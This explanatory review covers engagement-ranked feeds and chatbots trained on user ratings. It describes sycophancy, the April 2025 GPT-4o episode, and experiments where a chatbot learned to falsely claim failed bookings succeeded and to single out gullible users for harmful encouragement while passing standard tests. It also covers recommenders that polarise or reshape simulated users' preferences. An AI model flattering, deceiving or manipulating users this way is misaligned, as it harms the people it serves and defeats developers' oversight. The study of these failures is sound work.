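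The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary. On a bell curve, a rise of 0.5 SD takes someone from the middle to about the 69th percentile, and a rise of 0.06 SD takes them to about the 52nd.

| Outcome | Engagement ranking compared with newest first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the tweet's author | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
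| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 SD |

The ranking made readers feel more of every emotion the survey covered, including happiness, and overall they slightly preferred what it chose. This counts against the view that engagement ranking simply feeds people what they don't want. The gap between behaviour and stated preference (what people say they want when asked) appeared in political tweets, where the ranking did worse than no ranking.

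Milli and colleagues also asked people whether they wanted to see tweets like each of the roughly twenty they were shown, and built a third feed from each person's ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger and partisan hostility than the engagement feed, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, most of this side effect went away. They were choosing from only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter's ranking had already picked, so a platform with millions to choose from might get a different result.

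### Political attitudes

People who think worse of their political opponents just after reading a tweet may not think worse of them in general. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to look for lasting effects during the 2020 American election. They moved a random sample of users to a feed that showed the newest posts first and left the others on the usual ranking. Princeton's school of public affairs gives the samples as 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram (Princeton SPIA, 2023).

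The people who moved to a chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, so a chronological feed is not neutral or obviously healthier. After three months, their dislike of the other party, their positions on issues and their political knowledge had not changed significantly.

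A companion experiment tested Facebook feeds without reshared posts, the kind of content that had worried the company's researchers. According to the science news portal Scimex, removing these posts cut content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6 per cent. It had no significant effect on polarisation and lowered people's knowledge of the news.

These null results may mean that ranking has little influence on political attitudes, or that its influence came earlier and persisted, since everyone in the study had already been using ranked feeds for years. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could separate these explanations in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* because X let users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one or the other for about seven weeks.

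Among the quarter or so who had previously used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people who were already on the ranked feed, switching it off changed none of these views. This may be partly because the ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off.

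An experiment that only switches ranking off can therefore miss effects that switching it on would reveal. Whether a conservative shift counts as harm depends on one's politics, and the people whose views shifted were an unusual group who had chosen not to use X's default feed. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching ranking on or off had no significant effect on partisanship or on dislike of the other party. However, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did change that dislike by reordering hostile posts on X, as they report in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

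None of these experiments could measure the effect of changing a whole platform's ranking. Each changed the feeds of only some users, while politicians, journalists and everyone else kept writing for the ranking that most people saw. If engagement ranking has made posts angrier in general, participants with chronological feeds were reading those angrier posts too.

### Mood

In the largest experiment on mood, researchers asked people to leave a platform altogether. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 election for *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*. They offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy,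 depressed or anxious in the past four weeks.

Leaving Facebook improved an index of the three answers by 0.060 SD, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041 SD. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the many other outcomes they tested. The average improvement across both platforms was equivalent to 3.8 per cent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 SD, so the effect of leaving Facebook was roughly a fifth as large.

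The participants were willing to leave for $25 a week, and fewer than one per cent of the people Meta invited ended up in the study. They also knew whether they had been away for one week or six, which could have affected their answers. Allcott and colleagues found seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week, none with more than 1,955 participants. The smallest estimate from those experiments was 0.02 SD.

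Deactivation studies cannot isolate the effect of ranking, however precise their estimates, because people who leave Facebook also lose its adverts, its groups and their relatives' photographs, any of which might affect their mood. The experiment on X changed only the feed and found no significant effect on wellbeing. So there is fairly good evidence that leaving Facebook makes people slightly happier on average, but much less evidence that engagement ranking is the reason.

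### Time

Engagement ranking has a clearer effect on how long people stay, but it is harder to establish where that time comes from. Allcott and colleagues tracked phone use for some of their participants. Leaving Facebook cut their time on it by 37 minutes a day but their total app use by only 9 minutes. Leaving Instagram cut their time on it by 20 minutes a day, and their total app use did not fall significantly. People who leave one app may replace it with another.

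This also makes the small effects on mood harder to interpret. They are differences between using Facebook or Instagram and using whatever people replaced them with, which often included TikTok, YouTube and other apps with ranked feeds. If all of these apps do similar damage, an experiment that removes one of them will show little change in mood.

People may also stay on a platform because everyone else is there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up an app for four weeks. If other students stayed, they wanted an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. But they would have paid an average of $28 to have everyone, themselves included, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram, so the amounts they wanted for leaving on their own are weak evidence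 that the apps are worth having.

This is one way around the limit in the two-selves model. When a student's friends are all on TikTok, an evening away from it is worth less to her, so W falls and she opens the app even if she wishes it didn't exist. A platform can then make its users worse off without anybody misjudging their own interests. The trap doesn't depend on ranking, however, because a chronological TikTok that everyone used could have the same effect.

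### Young users and the trials over addictive design

The average effect can be small even if a few people are harmed a lot. If six per cent of Facebook's users improved by one standard deviation (SD) when they left and nobody else changed, the average improvement would still be 0.06 SD. Allcott and colleagues looked for groups with larger effects and found that women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD when they left Instagram, more than twice as much as any other combination of age and sex. People over 35 gained the most from leaving Facebook. The researchers had not planned these comparisons, and the evidence that the Instagram groups differ was borderline (p = 0.062).

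The participants in that study and in the Twitter audit were all adults, but much of the public concern is about children. In early 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard a case about a child's use of social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old called Kaley in court, had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She accused the companies of hooking her as a child and causing anxiety, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. On 25 March the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing their platforms and in failing to warn of the risks. Jurors awarded $3 million in compensation and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent of the harm (Duffy, 2026, *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial*).

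Meta and Google disputed the verdict, and Google said it would appeal. The award, including punitive damages, was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The case was a bellwether, a trial meant to guide how others are resolved, and the first of more than 1,500 similar cases.

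The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million, according to FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026). That case was about misleading users about safety and failing to protect children from sexual predators, so it has little bearing on whether feeds are addictive.

Kaley's lawyers had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness, not that social media was the only or main cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*. Meta blamed her turbulent home life, and jurors could have accepted that it mattered a great deal and still found against the company. They were judging one person's history and couldn't observe how she would have grown up without the apps. The verdict is therefore compatible with the small average effects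 in the experiments, and it can't be used to estimate how many other users suffered similar harm.

It also provides little evidence about ranking. American law shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so the judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos that Kaley saw. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, which a platform could keep even if it stopped ranking videos by engagement.

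## What happens when chatbots are trained on what users approve of or return to?

A feed only selects from what other people have made, but a chatbot writes each reply for the person reading it, so training it on approval changes what it writes. One common result is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

### One reply at a time

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she was right to hang up on her sister. The chatbot could tell her that she was protecting herself, or it could ask what her sister might have heard. If 80 per cent of people in her position would give the first reply a thumbs-up and 60 per cent the second, a reward model fitted to their ratings will score the first higher. Training will then make replies like it more common.

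Suppose also that each reply of the first kind has a one per cent chance of permanently putting her off phoning her sister. Nobody rating a single reply would notice a risk that small. But if she asks something similar every week, the sisters have about a 41 per cent chance of being estranged after a year. Her ratings would not reflect this, because she gave each one within seconds of reading the reply and had no reason to change it later.

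Paid raters mostly judge answers to other people's questions, so they have less at stake when an answer tells the person asking that she was right. Companies are increasingly interested in using their customers' own ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, give three reasons: these ratings are free, they fit the company's commercial interests, and they allow a chatbot to suit each user's tastes. They also warn that a user's messages can reveal a good deal about what she would like to hear, whereas a chatbot normally has no information about the paid rater who will score it.

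A company could also train a chatbot on whether people come back. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up does, but the woman who no longer phones her sister may well open the app more often.

Even raters who are not involved in a dispute themselves tend to favour answers that agree with the user. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean blog post about agreeable chatbots, summarises research published in 2023 by Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude. Both people and reward models more often chose answers that matched the user's stated opinion, and they sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

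### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

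OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed the update's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

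A new signal can do this without any change to the old one. In an invented example, a candid reply scores 0.7 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 on the main signal and 0.8 on users' ratings.

| Weight on users' ratings | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.30 |

At a weight of 0.5 the candid reply still scores higher, so a small trial of the new signal would look harmless. Once the weight passes two-thirds, the flattering reply scores higher. Other changes that favour flattery would lower that threshold, which may be why improvements that were harmless individually caused problems together. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and gave no figures for how much each change contributed.

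Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also ran an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update, but this was weak evidence of quality because the test relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its advice has improved.

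Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the favourable numbers and went ahead with the release, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good, and to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

### Singling out the users who can be swayed

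OpenAI's episode lasted a few days and affected everyone, which is partly why people noticed it so quickly. The harm was much harder to see in experiments by Williams and colleagues. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

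In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the tool and tended to react badly when told about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, simulated users confided in the chatbot as they might in a therapist. Some said they wanted to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and they rewarded replies that supported these wishes. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging them.

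Most real people would presumably object to such advice, so the researchers reran the therapy setting so that only a small share of users rewarded it. These users' background descriptions implied they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up 2 per cent of the population, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

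To see why, suppose the 2 per cent approve only of encouragement and everyone else approves only of caution. A chatbot that cautions everybody earns approval in 98 per cent of conversations, and one that encourages everybody earns it in 2 per cent. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart can reach 100 per cent. The reward for targeting the vulnerable group shrinks as the group gets smaller, but it stays above zero as long as the chatbot has some clue about who is in the group.

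Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. This had little effect in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up three-quarters of the data. They also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot only switched from outright lies to subtler attempts to discourage people from booking. When the researchers had the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

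The researchers found the same pattern in larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, but never tested it on real people. They had set up the simulated users to reward bad advice, so the experiments can't show how many real users would do the same. The results do show that a developer can't rely on such users being rare, and that average ratings may look excellent while a few people get terrible advice.

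### Quarrels with other people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a milder form of sycophancy that could affect far more people. It tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on three sets of questions and statements about personal matters, and measured how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

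One set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average. They also endorsed 47 per cent of a set of harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

The paper reports that when users asked for general advice, models endorsed their actions 48 per cent more than people did. The Decoder reads such figures as percentage points above a human rate of 39 per cent, which matches the labels on the paper's chart. On that reading, the models endorsed the user's actions about 87 per cent of the time, with individual models ranging from 77 to 94 per cent.

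These percentages count only replies that clearly took a side. A typical model did so in 885 of 3,027 cases for the general advice questions and 1,432 of 6,560 for the harmful actions. When the models took a side, they were much more likely than people to approve, but most of their replies to these two sets took no clear side.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the Reddit disputes and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, participants recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Afterwards, everyone rated from 1 to 7 how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends.

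| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures show the difference between people who got the supportive reply and those who got the critical one. Warm wording made no significant difference to either outcome. Participants trusted a reply less if they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced their judgement just as much. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had read a supportive one.

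People also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. They rated its replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more, and were 13 per cent more inclined to return with similar questions. A company that trained on any of these reactions would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Users are unlikely to correct for this themselves. According to Stanford University (2026), where most of the research team worked, participants rated the supportive and critical chatbots as equally objective.

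Cheng and colleagues assigned replies at random, so the difference in replies must have caused the difference in attitudes. But the experiments had no neutral group, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. The effect is also harder to call harmful in the live chats, where it was smallest. Readers of the Reddit posts had agreed who was at fault, but nobody had heard the other side of the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers measured intentions immediately after one conversation, so they don't know who eventually made amends.

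Lee recounts a 2026 study in *Computers in Human Behavior* by Braeden Hall and William Hart, in which 438 people each chose a relationship problem they cared about and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated their views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed talking to it more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, and wrote longer and more developed answers.

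The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one. This suggests that the agreeable condition is close to what people normally get, which partly fills the gap left by Cheng and colleagues. However, Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned, which may differ from what they learned, and longer answers aren't necessarily wiser. They also studied only one conversation per person on one kind of problem. Someone who uses a challenging chatbot for six months might come to trust it more, or might stop using it.

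The results still show that which chatbot people favour depends on the question. They favour the one that validates them when asked which they would use again, but the one that argues with them when asked which taught them something. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes a survey in which users also said they wanted chatbots to challenge and correct them more. People may enjoy being challenged less than they expect, but thumbs-up ratings don't record this stated preference.

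Political conversations show a similar pattern. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a series of experiments, the third with 1,183 people. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while talking to one that disagreed with them did the opposite. However, Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) reports an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AI systems tend to move users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. The same chatbot could correct a man's mistaken belief about vaccines and, in its next reply, assure him that he was right to shout at his brother.

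### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Experiments with volunteers can't show how often such exchanges happen in ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers, some of whom work for Anthropic, used its models to classify the conversations rather than reading users' messages themselves.

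They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that users will come away with false beliefs, defer to the chatbot's moral judgements, or let it make decisions that ought to reflect their own values. In some of the severe cases, Claude confirmed people's suspicions that relatives or government agencies were stalking them. In others, it called a partner toxic and told the user to leave, or wrote romantic messages that the user sent word for word.

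Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 such cases daily. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

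These figures are rough, and the researchers warn against treating them as precise estimates. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, but the scale has only four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe. A classifier that rated every case "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe cases.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, for all three risks and across all subject areas. Among conversations with signs that harm had occurred, ratings were still above average when the user had apparently adopted a false belief, but far below average when the user had gone against their own values by acting on the chatbot's advice or judgement.

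The scores are low partly because regret was one of the signs that researchers looked for. Even so, they suggest that ratings reflect harm only when the user has noticed it. Someone who immediately regrets sending a message that Claude wrote can press the thumbs-down button, but a man who now believes that his colleagues are spying on him may be grateful to the chatbot that confirmed it.

This evidence is observational. People decide whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. They may have liked those conversations for other reasons, such as getting a quick answer at a difficult time.

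The researchers then tested whether Anthropic's own training would push Claude towards such replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite them, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to choose the best. Anthropic had trained this reward model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more replies barely changed how often the chosen reply was disempowering. Unlike users' ratings, the reward model apparently didn't favour disempowering replies, but it did little to reduce them either.

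### Attachment and return visits

Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, depend on people coming back. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Irvine and colleagues as an example of a company optimising a chatbot for engagement with real users. A company can test such training by randomly assigning people to the old or the new model and counting how many return. This would show whether the training caused more visits, but to find out whether the visits did people any good, the company would also have to measure something like loneliness or sleep for long enough to detect a change.

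Claude is a general assistant, but some people use it as a companion. Sharma and colleagues analysed 4,150 conversations with signs of moderate or severe attachment. Users most often treated Claude as a substitute for a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. In one group of severe cases, people kept files of shared memories and anniversaries so that the relationship could continue across conversations. More than half of them described the relationship as real rather than role play.

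In a separate group of 3,850 conversations, users showed signs of moderate or severe reliance on Claude. About a quarter appeared to have nobody else to turn to. Heavy use may have driven other people away, or isolated people may have been more likely to become heavy users. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because each transcript covers a single conversation. To do that, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, preferably after randomly assigning them to different chatbots.

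Some people already make important choices with a chatbot's help. Lee reports that South Korea's health ministry and a state research institute surveyed 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. About 44 per cent had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8 per cent of those said they had followed its advice in a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner. The survey doesn't show whether the advice was sycophantic or the decisions were bad. But resigning is hard to undo, and a rating given at the end of the conversation comes too early to reflect how the decision turned out.

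### Has sycophancy been reduced?

Developers have known about the problem since April 2025 and have had good reason to fix it. Instructions alone can reduce it substantially. Lee describes a test that the news site Tech Xplore covered in October 2026. Lorenzo de la Rosa and Vijay Madisetti of Georgia Tech ran 1,280 simulated conversations between eight AI models and users with delusional beliefs. Telling the models not to reinforce a belief just to please the user cut the number of replies that affirmed delusions by 73.8 per cent. Also having the models check their answers before replying brought the reduction to 77 per cent.

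This is good evidence that sycophancy in language models is avoidable. It doesn't show that the chatbots people use have improved, because the researchers added the instruction themselves and simulated the users. A company could add a similar instruction, but if its customers prefer being agreed with, it risks losing some of them to a competitor that doesn't add one.

Evidence from ordinary products is less encouraging. Hall and Hart's unmodified chatbot still resembled the validating one. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of disempowerment potential became more common in the rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June. The increase also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics can't fully explain it. The trend is evidence against any confident claim that the problem was disappearing in 2025, but it doesn't prove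 that the models got worse, because users may have become more willing to confide in Claude or different people may have started leaving ratings.

A falling score on a sycophancy test can also mislead, depending on what the test measures. Cheng and colleagues point out that earlier tests mostly checked whether a model would agree with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. A model could pass every such test and still flatter people about their behaviour. It could even flatter them by disagreeing, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies that they did what was right for them.

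A low average score also wouldn't rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues observed. They gave their trained models standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even for models trained on users who all rewarded harmful advice. The therapy chatbot scored no differently from the original model when only 2 per cent of its users rewarded such advice. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores without making the therapy chatbot any less harmful. The tests didn't include the kinds of user the chatbot had learned to exploit, so a developer would have to check its replies to those users.

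## Can a system raise its score by changing what people want?

The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained gained extra approval by identifying the few users who already wanted harmful encouragement. A system that serves the same person many times can also raise its score by changing that person's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

A hypothetical news app has a reader who enjoys local news. In the first week, she would read local news for 6 hours or political arguments for 4, depending on which the app showed her. A week of local news would leave her tastes unchanged, but a week of political arguments would make her want more of them. In the second week, she would then read political arguments for 10 hours or local news for only 3.

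| First week | Second week | Total hours |
|---|---|---|
| Local news (6) | Local news (6) | 12 |
| Local news (6) | Political rows (4) | 10 |
| Political rows (4) | Local news (3) | 7 |
| Political rows (4) | Political rows (10) | 14 |

A system that maximises the two-week total shows her political rows throughout. A system that maximises each week separately gets no credit in the first week for hours she will spend in the second. It starts with local news because 6 hours is more than 4, and so her tastes never change.

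The further ahead the system plans, the more it gains by changing her tastes, because the first week of rows loses 2 hours and every later week gains 4. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a general version for simple worlds in which a person has two possible sets of preferences and can't return from the second to the first. If the average reward per step is higher after the shift, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause it, however large the initial loss, because the later gains will eventually exceed that loss.

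A short horizon removes this incentive but not every harmful influence. If the reader would spend 7 hours on political rows in the first week, the short-sighted system would show them too, and would change her tastes as a side effect. Planning ahead can also protect her. Suppose she spends 7 hours on the rows but becomes so disillusioned that she reads for only 3 hours the next week. The short-sighted system still shows her the rows, while the planner avoids them because she would read for only 10 hours over the two weeks, instead of 12 without them. Clickbait works like this, and Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding it was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

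### How a short-sighted system can stop being short-sighted

A developer who relies on a short horizon for protection can lose that protection without noticing. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, demonstrated this with a small game in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate, and the baseline agents almost never did.

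The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of an agent at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, agents often cooperated. Copies that had recently cooperated tended to score better, so the selection step favoured them, even though the reward hadn't changed. Q-learning, another standard method, failed the test even without a selection step. In three of five runs, its agents kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

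For a recommender, cooperating would mean getting fewer clicks today in order to change the user. A platform that tried several short-sighted ranking models and kept the one with the best retention after three months would be selecting in a similar way.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. In the simulation, showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the audience shrank more quickly towards a single type of user. Accuracy rises when hard-to-predict users leave, just as it does when their tastes change. The researchers had built the drift into the simulation, so they showed only that a change in training method can increase it. They also tried moving each learner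 to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it couldn't benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the game but not in the news simulation.

### Recommenders that polarise or steer simulated users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) trained a long-horizon recommender on five simulated users, who received 30 political articles each. A "strong left" user, for example, started with a 40 per cent chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking a centrist or right-wing one. Each article from the opposing side made users more likely to click articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

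For left-wing users, the recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and switched to left-wing articles for the second half, when they clicked more than they would have at the start. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist user centrist articles, because the simulation included no way to polarise that user.

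Polarising users may have gained the recommender little. A simple policy that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session, then stuck with whichever had done best, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because the recommender kept learning to polarise users when a less manipulative policy would have done about as well. A platform might also lose little by avoiding such strategies. The researchers based the polarising effect on research into social media users but simplified it heavily, and they acknowledge that the simulation shows little about how the behaviour would appear on a real platform.

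A platform could try to detect such effects before releasing a new recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose training a model on records of what users saw and chose, then using it to simulate how their preferences would change under the new system. They compare the simulated preferences with those users started with and those they would develop under random recommendations. They tested the idea on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check.

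| Recommender | Engagement value by preferences at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the long term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender earned 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items users chose from it had no value when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the other two measures to its objective fixed this and reduced its engagement by about 30 per cent. The researchers had trained the recommender on those two measures, so its improvement on them is unsurprising. The penalty worked almost as well when they trained the recommender only on the learned model of users, which is a more useful result.

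Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which shifting preferences would raise the system's score, so we can infer little about real platforms from the size of the gain. Their method also requires an assumption about how preferences produce choices, which is hard to verify when nobody can observe the preferences. And it penalises welcome changes along with unwelcome ones, so a music service would be penalised for introducing someone to jazz.

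### Evidence from real platforms

There is only indirect field evidence that deployed systems raise their scores by changing what people want. The three simulation papers measured no effects on people, and the 2024 paper is purely theoretical. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. They also cited work by YouTube, Meta and others on recommenders that plan for long-term engagement, so some real systems may plan far enough ahead to do this.

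Researchers can show that a deployed system raises its score this way only if they establish that its recommendations change what people want, that the change increases later engagement, and that training favoured the recommendations for this reason. Kasirzadeh and Evans frame the last requirement as a comparison, asking whether the same training would have produced different recommendations if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

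Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X supports the first of these claims, at least for political views. Switching on the ranked feed moved some users' views and raised their engagement. However, the feed may have raised engagement by showing livelier posts, whether or not users' views changed.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a more recent field experiment, in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. Engagement stayed changed after the campaign ended. The paper attributes this to the recommender, which had learned from people's responses to the campaign and changed the mix of categories in their feeds. This doesn't prove that people's tastes changed, because the recommender may have discovered interests they already had. The paper suggests using such campaigns to find latent preferences.

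*The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reviews studies in which recommendations narrowed people's choices or reduced the variety of what they listened to. People may choose from a narrower range because the system offers them less, even if their tastes haven't changed. The review's evidence that exposure shapes preferences comes from simulations. Together, these studies make it plausible that real recommenders shift tastes, but they don't show that any deployed system has learned to do so because it raises its score.

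### Whose preferences should count?

The news app's reader would have objected beforehand to becoming someone who loves political arguments, but now she is glad to have them.

Carroll and colleagues give a similar example with numbers in their 2024 paper. Bob initially rates being shown a conspiracy theory at −100, but the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Ten showings are worth 800 if we judge each by his preferences at the time, −1,000 by his original preferences, and 1,000 by his final ones. The paper compares eight ways to choose which preferences should count.

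| Preferences that decide | Main trouble |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The system gains by making the person easier to satisfy |
| Those the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Those the person starts with | The system may entrench early mistakes |
| Those the person would have developed without the system | The system can't help people improve on that course, and may still influence them badly |
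| Those at each moment, provided the system doesn't alter how they develop | The system may be unable to do anything useful |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| One privileged set, such as the person's preferences without their biases | Somebody has to choose the set |
| Every set the person could come to have, with a veto for each | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

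Recommenders that maximise long-term engagement use the first answer by default. Training a chatbot on ratings people give after reading its replies is closer to the second, and this is one way to understand sycophancy.

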